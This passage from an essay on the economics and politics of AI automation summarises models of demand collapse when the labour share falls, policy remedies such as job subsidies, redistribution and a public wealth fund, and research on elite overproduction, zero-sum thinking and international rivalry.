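Baseline spending is what people would buy whatever their income. In Imas's example, it is 38. Workers receive 60 per cent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners receive the rest and spend 20 cents. On average, 62 cents of each extra dollar is spent and 38 cents is saved, so output is 38/0.38, or 100. AI then cuts workers' share of income to 5 per cent. Goods become cheaper, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Average spending from each extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents, and output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52.

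The result depends on how much more people buy when goods become cheap. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

| Baseline spending after AI | Output shrinks if the labour share falls below |
|---|---|
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 76 | 6% |
| 80 | never |

Imas doubts that output would shrink, partly because he thinks the labour share would have to fall a long way first. Judging by the table, it would have to fall that far only if people respond to cheap goods much more strongly than in his example. They might, if Trammell is right that inventors will keep finding new things to sell.

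The simple model also treats the money owners save as lost. Normally, interest rates would fall until firms borrowed and invested that money. But when Imas adds investment to the model, investment has to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than half to prevent a slump, and interest rates may not be able to fall far enough for that to happen.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, think policy could decide whether AI brings a slump or a boom. In their model, a central bank that cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed sets off a wave of investment. But automation reduces the demand for workers, so firms will keep them all only if real wages fall. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so real wages fall mainly through rising prices, and the bank has to accept more inflation. Later, workers may spend so little that the bank would need an interest rate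 below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest subsidising jobs, which lowers firms' costs and supports workers' incomes. Job subsidies would suit a society that wants to keep people in work better than one that wants more leisure.

Redistribution addresses the problem directly, but it might have to be very large. In Imas's example, output stays at 100 only if 57 per cent of income goes to people who spend 90 cents of each extra dollar. Wages give them only 5 per cent, so taxes or dividends would have to transfer another 52 per cent of national income to them. If cheap goods raised baseline spending to 60, the transfer would fall to 24 per cent.

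Competition for status could also keep spending up, because people who compare themselves with others are hard to satisfy. Imas calls the demand for human-made goods a "release valve". In his example, output would stay at 100 without any transfers if owners spent 58 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20. The effect would also depend on what they bought. An owner who pays $50 million for a beach house gives the money to another owner, who may save it. If she hires gardeners and musicians, the money goes to people who will spend it. Contest goods would also sustain production, though rivals' purchases would largely cancel each other out. If poorer households borrowed to keep up, competition for status would support spending for a while but risk a debt crisis later.

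A slower danger is that people save too little. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages for retirement, and their savings pay for machines. When software lowers wages, the young save less and the economy runs short of machines. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 per cent and then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting level, even though the technology has improved. A higher saving rate makes people permanently better off.

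Imas recommends a public wealth fund because it would give people both money to spend and capital. He would not let them sell their shares, because those who sold could end up with neither wages nor capital.

Free time that people choose would threaten the economy less. If people work less because they prefer the time, firms sell less than they could, but nobody is short of money for the things they want. Payments that do not shrink with people's hours, such as mortgages and interest on government debt, could still cause trouble.

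All these results come from models. No economy has yet lost most of its wages to machines, so nobody can check how the machines' owners would spend the income.

### From blocked careers to political conflict

A growing economy can still have unstable politics, because growth does not create more seats in parliament or more places at the top of a profession. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, thinks elite overproduction is a common cause of revolts and civil wars. His *Research Framework* defines it as "more elites and elite aspirants than the society can provide positions for". Their rivalry also drives up conspicuous consumption, so it takes more and more money to count as elite. In his theory, some disappointed aspirants then lead discontented ordinary people against a weakened state.

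Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, measure the danger with a simple product:

political stress = popular discontent × elite competition × state weakness

Popular discontent rises when wages fall relative to output per person, and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties. Elite competition rises as the elite grows and falls as its members' average income rises. State weakness increases with public debt and distrust of government.

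Suppose workers' share of income falls from 50 to 40 per cent, so wages fall by a fifth relative to output, and the elite doubles in size. Popular discontent then rises by a quarter. The elite's share of income rises from 50 to 60 per cent, but twice as many people divide it, so each gets 40 per cent less. Elite competition is therefore 3.3 times as high, and political stress is about four times as high, even if the state is no weaker.

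In 2010, Turchin used this model to forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe, where riots had been declining for decades. Turchin and Korotayev found that demonstrations and riots then became about ten times as frequent in the United States and rose sharply in Britain, France, Italy and Spain.

The forecast could have been right for the wrong reasons. *The structural-demographic theory revisited* (Georgescu, 2023) notes that Turchin and Korotayev calculated the size and income of the American elite from wages instead of measuring them. In their model, elite incomes fall after about 1987, but the richest fifth of households actually kept increasing their share of income. When Georgescu used measured figures, the stress index stayed flat. The model's other variables explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in political instability. Georgescu also attributes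 falling relative wages mainly to automation, while Turchin blames a surplus of workers. AI could therefore increase popular discontent even if Turchin is wrong about elites.

In Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, Yascha Mounk objects that Turchin keeps changing what he means by the elite. If he means graduates, most do well, and only about 5 per cent of recent American graduates were unemployed when Mounk wrote. If he means famous writers and professors, there have always been too many applicants for those positions, and most who fail find decent work elsewhere. Mounk's argument is weaker if AI also closes off that other work. Young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI have already fallen behind their peers in employment.

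Mounk thinks the idea fits poorer countries that educated people faster than they created jobs for them. In 1960, South Korea's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb, and student protests brought down the government that year. *The People Want the Fall of the Regime* (Campante and Chor, 2011) also links the Arab uprisings to rising education in weak economies. *Squeezed from the top* (Muñoz-Rodríguez, Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) uses Turchin's theory to explain the 2019 unrest in Chile.

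In *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) found 35 works on the theory. Sixteen applied it to particular cases, and only two, Georgescu's study and Turchin and Korotayev's own, set out to test it.

The formula could also mislead in a country that shared AI's gains. It measures hardship by wages, so its estimate of political stress would rise without limit as wages approached zero, even if everyone lived comfortably on dividends.

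### Envy, expected losses and zero-sum thinking

People may turn to violence because they expect their lives to get worse, rather than because inequality makes them feel they have less than they deserve (relative deprivation). Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Poor Prospects—Not Inequality—Motivate Political Violence*, used surveys from many African countries to distinguish people who thought they were worse off than others from people who expected their own situation to get worse. Only the expectation of decline seemed to motivate violence. This fits Alexis de Tocqueville's observation, summarised in *Social movements and collective behavior*, that people rebel when their lives get worse after a period of improvement, while permanent misery leads to despair.

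If the same is true in rich countries, an accountant who expects AI to take her job is a greater political risk than one who envies a billionaire. A guaranteed income introduced before the job losses could then do more for stability than a tax that only narrowed the gap between the richest and everyone else.

Inequality between groups is more dangerous. Hillesund and Østby (2022), in *Horizontal inequalities, political violence, and nonviolent conflict mobilization*, consider its link to civil war well established. The Asia Foundation, in *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* (2020), is more cautious and accepts the link only for economic and political inequality between ethnic groups at the national level. AI would therefore be more likely to cause violence if its gains went mainly to one ethnic group than if the winners came from all groups.

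People may also come to see the whole economy as a contest. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,400 Americans on whether some people's gains come at others' expense, for example between rich and poor or between citizens and immigrants. People whose answers were more zero-sum wanted more redistribution, even if they were rich, and tighter limits on immigration. Democrats with the most zero-sum answers were also unusually likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2016.

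Zero-sum thinking could lead to either solidarity or hostility. If AI made people think this way, a country might tax its richest citizens more heavily while shutting out foreigners.

People's scores were also about 0.02 lower for each step they had risen above their parents on a five-point income scale, while falling below their parents made little difference. But these steps measure rank, and not everyone can rise in rank at once. If AI closed off the careers that used to let people overtake their parents, even a large general rise in income would not replace the experience of moving up in rank.

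### Whether growth makes people more tolerant

Benjamin Friedman is more hopeful about growth. He argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that people judge how they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. When most families live better than they used to, getting ahead of others matters less to them, so they are more willing to give minorities and immigrants a chance than when incomes stagnate and they guard their position.

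Friedman supports this with the history of several countries, but the Depression of the 1930s only partly fits his argument. It helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany, as he would expect, but in the United States it led to the New Deal. History of this kind cannot separate the effects of growth from those of everything else that changed at the same time.

Chinoy and colleagues tested this more systematically, using surveys from many countries. People who grew up while the economy was growing faster were less inclined to zero-sum thinking, even compared with others from the same country. But the effect was small. An extra five percentage points of annual growth throughout the first twenty years of life, which is a very large difference, was associated with a zero-sum thinking score only about 0.02 lower.

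Friedman's argument depends on growth that reaches most people. If AI's gains went only to owners, national income could rise sharply while most families saw no progress. His argument also raises a problem for the leisure view, because a society that took all its gains as free time would have no rise in consumption to compare with its past. It might remain tolerant only if people counted shorter hours as progress.

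Having separate ways to gain status could also calm politics. Nozick's idea was that people protect their self-esteem by valuing different things, and someone who loses in one contest but wins in another has less reason to overturn the political order. The political scientist Joel Selway (2011) found that civil wars were much rarer in countries where ethnic divisions did not coincide with those of class, region and religion. This is only an analogy for status in hobbies and clubs. No study has shown that a lawyer who loses her career to AI becomes less angry about it by winning chess tournaments, and she would still need an income.

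### What citizens could still bargain with

Workers have often won concessions because rulers and employers needed them. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a month and a month-long general strike would stop 60 of them. The owners would give up as much as 60 units to avoid it. If machines did nearly all the work and a strike stopped only 5 units, the owners would offer no more than 5. Governments that relied on machines for policing and defence would also depend less on the loyalty of soldiers and police.

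Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) argued that Europe's nineteenth-century elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Promises of higher spending would not have satisfied the crowds, since the elites could break them once the unrest ended. The vote gave people a way to enforce such promises. Oh and colleagues found that hours fell as workers gained political power, which suggests that shorter working weeks depended partly on the same leverage.

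Oil states may offer a preview of AI abundance, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue without needing much work or tax from their citizens. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

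Retired people are another reason for doubt. They cannot strike, yet democracies pay them large pensions, partly because so many of them vote. Citizens without jobs could protect their incomes the same way, as long as elections decided who governed. They would be more vulnerable if a few owners could buy political influence, or if a government could ignore an election without fearing a strike or a mutiny.

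According to Imas, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson warn that if human expertise lost its economic value, societies would need new ways to distribute income and keep democracy stable. This affects both leisure and redistribution, because a government that no longer needed its citizens could cancel their benefits or change property law to take away any shares they owned.

### Why richer governments may still compete

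Governments might remain rivals even if their citizens had everything they wanted, because weapons protect a country only if they match those of its rivals. Suppose two rival countries have equal economies and each spends 3 per cent of output on its armed forces. AI then makes one country ten times richer and the other five times richer. Both could end poverty, but the poorer country would have to spend 6 per cent of its output to match the military spending of the richer one, if that country still spent 3 per cent.

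Unequal progress can also give a country a reason to attack before it falls further behind. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) explained why bargaining may fail to prevent this. For example, two countries might dispute a territory worth 100, where a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Today the country with the weaker economy has an even chance of winning, so it can expect a net gain of 40 from a war. In five years, its rival's AI weapons will have cut its chance of winning to 20 per cent and its expected gain to 10. The rival can offer half the territory now, but cannot prove that it won't take most of it back later. The weaker country may therefore fight now, although both would do better by sharing the territory peacefully.

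This argument relies only on fear, but governments also seem to care about standing for its own sake. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Richard Ned Lebow examined 94 wars since 1648 that involved leading or rising powers. Standing made up 58 per cent of the motives he identified, and security only 18 per cent. These figures depend on his reading of what leaders wanted, and leaders may describe a war for territory as a matter of honour.

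Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) measured countries' standing by their diplomatic ties and compared it with their military and economic strength. Countries that received less recognition than their strength would suggest were more likely to start conflicts. The link may not be causal, because other countries may withdraw their ambassadors from a government that already looks aggressive. But the finding suggests AI could create new grievances if it makes some countries powerful before others are willing to treat them as equals.

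Wealth gives governments some reasons to avoid war as well. Rich countries usually gain more from trade and technology than from conquering land, and Erik Gartzke (2007) found that economic development and financial integration made wars less likely. Governments can also compete for prestige without fighting. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to put people into space, although the same rocket technology could carry warheads.

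Redistribution within a country would do little to ease military rivalry, since it wouldn't change the balance between countries. If machines did almost all the work, a country's citizens might be able to take more time off without weakening its armed forces. But they would still compete with those forces for what the machines produced, and a government that feared falling behind its rivals could spend the gains from AI on weapons before citizens received them as income.
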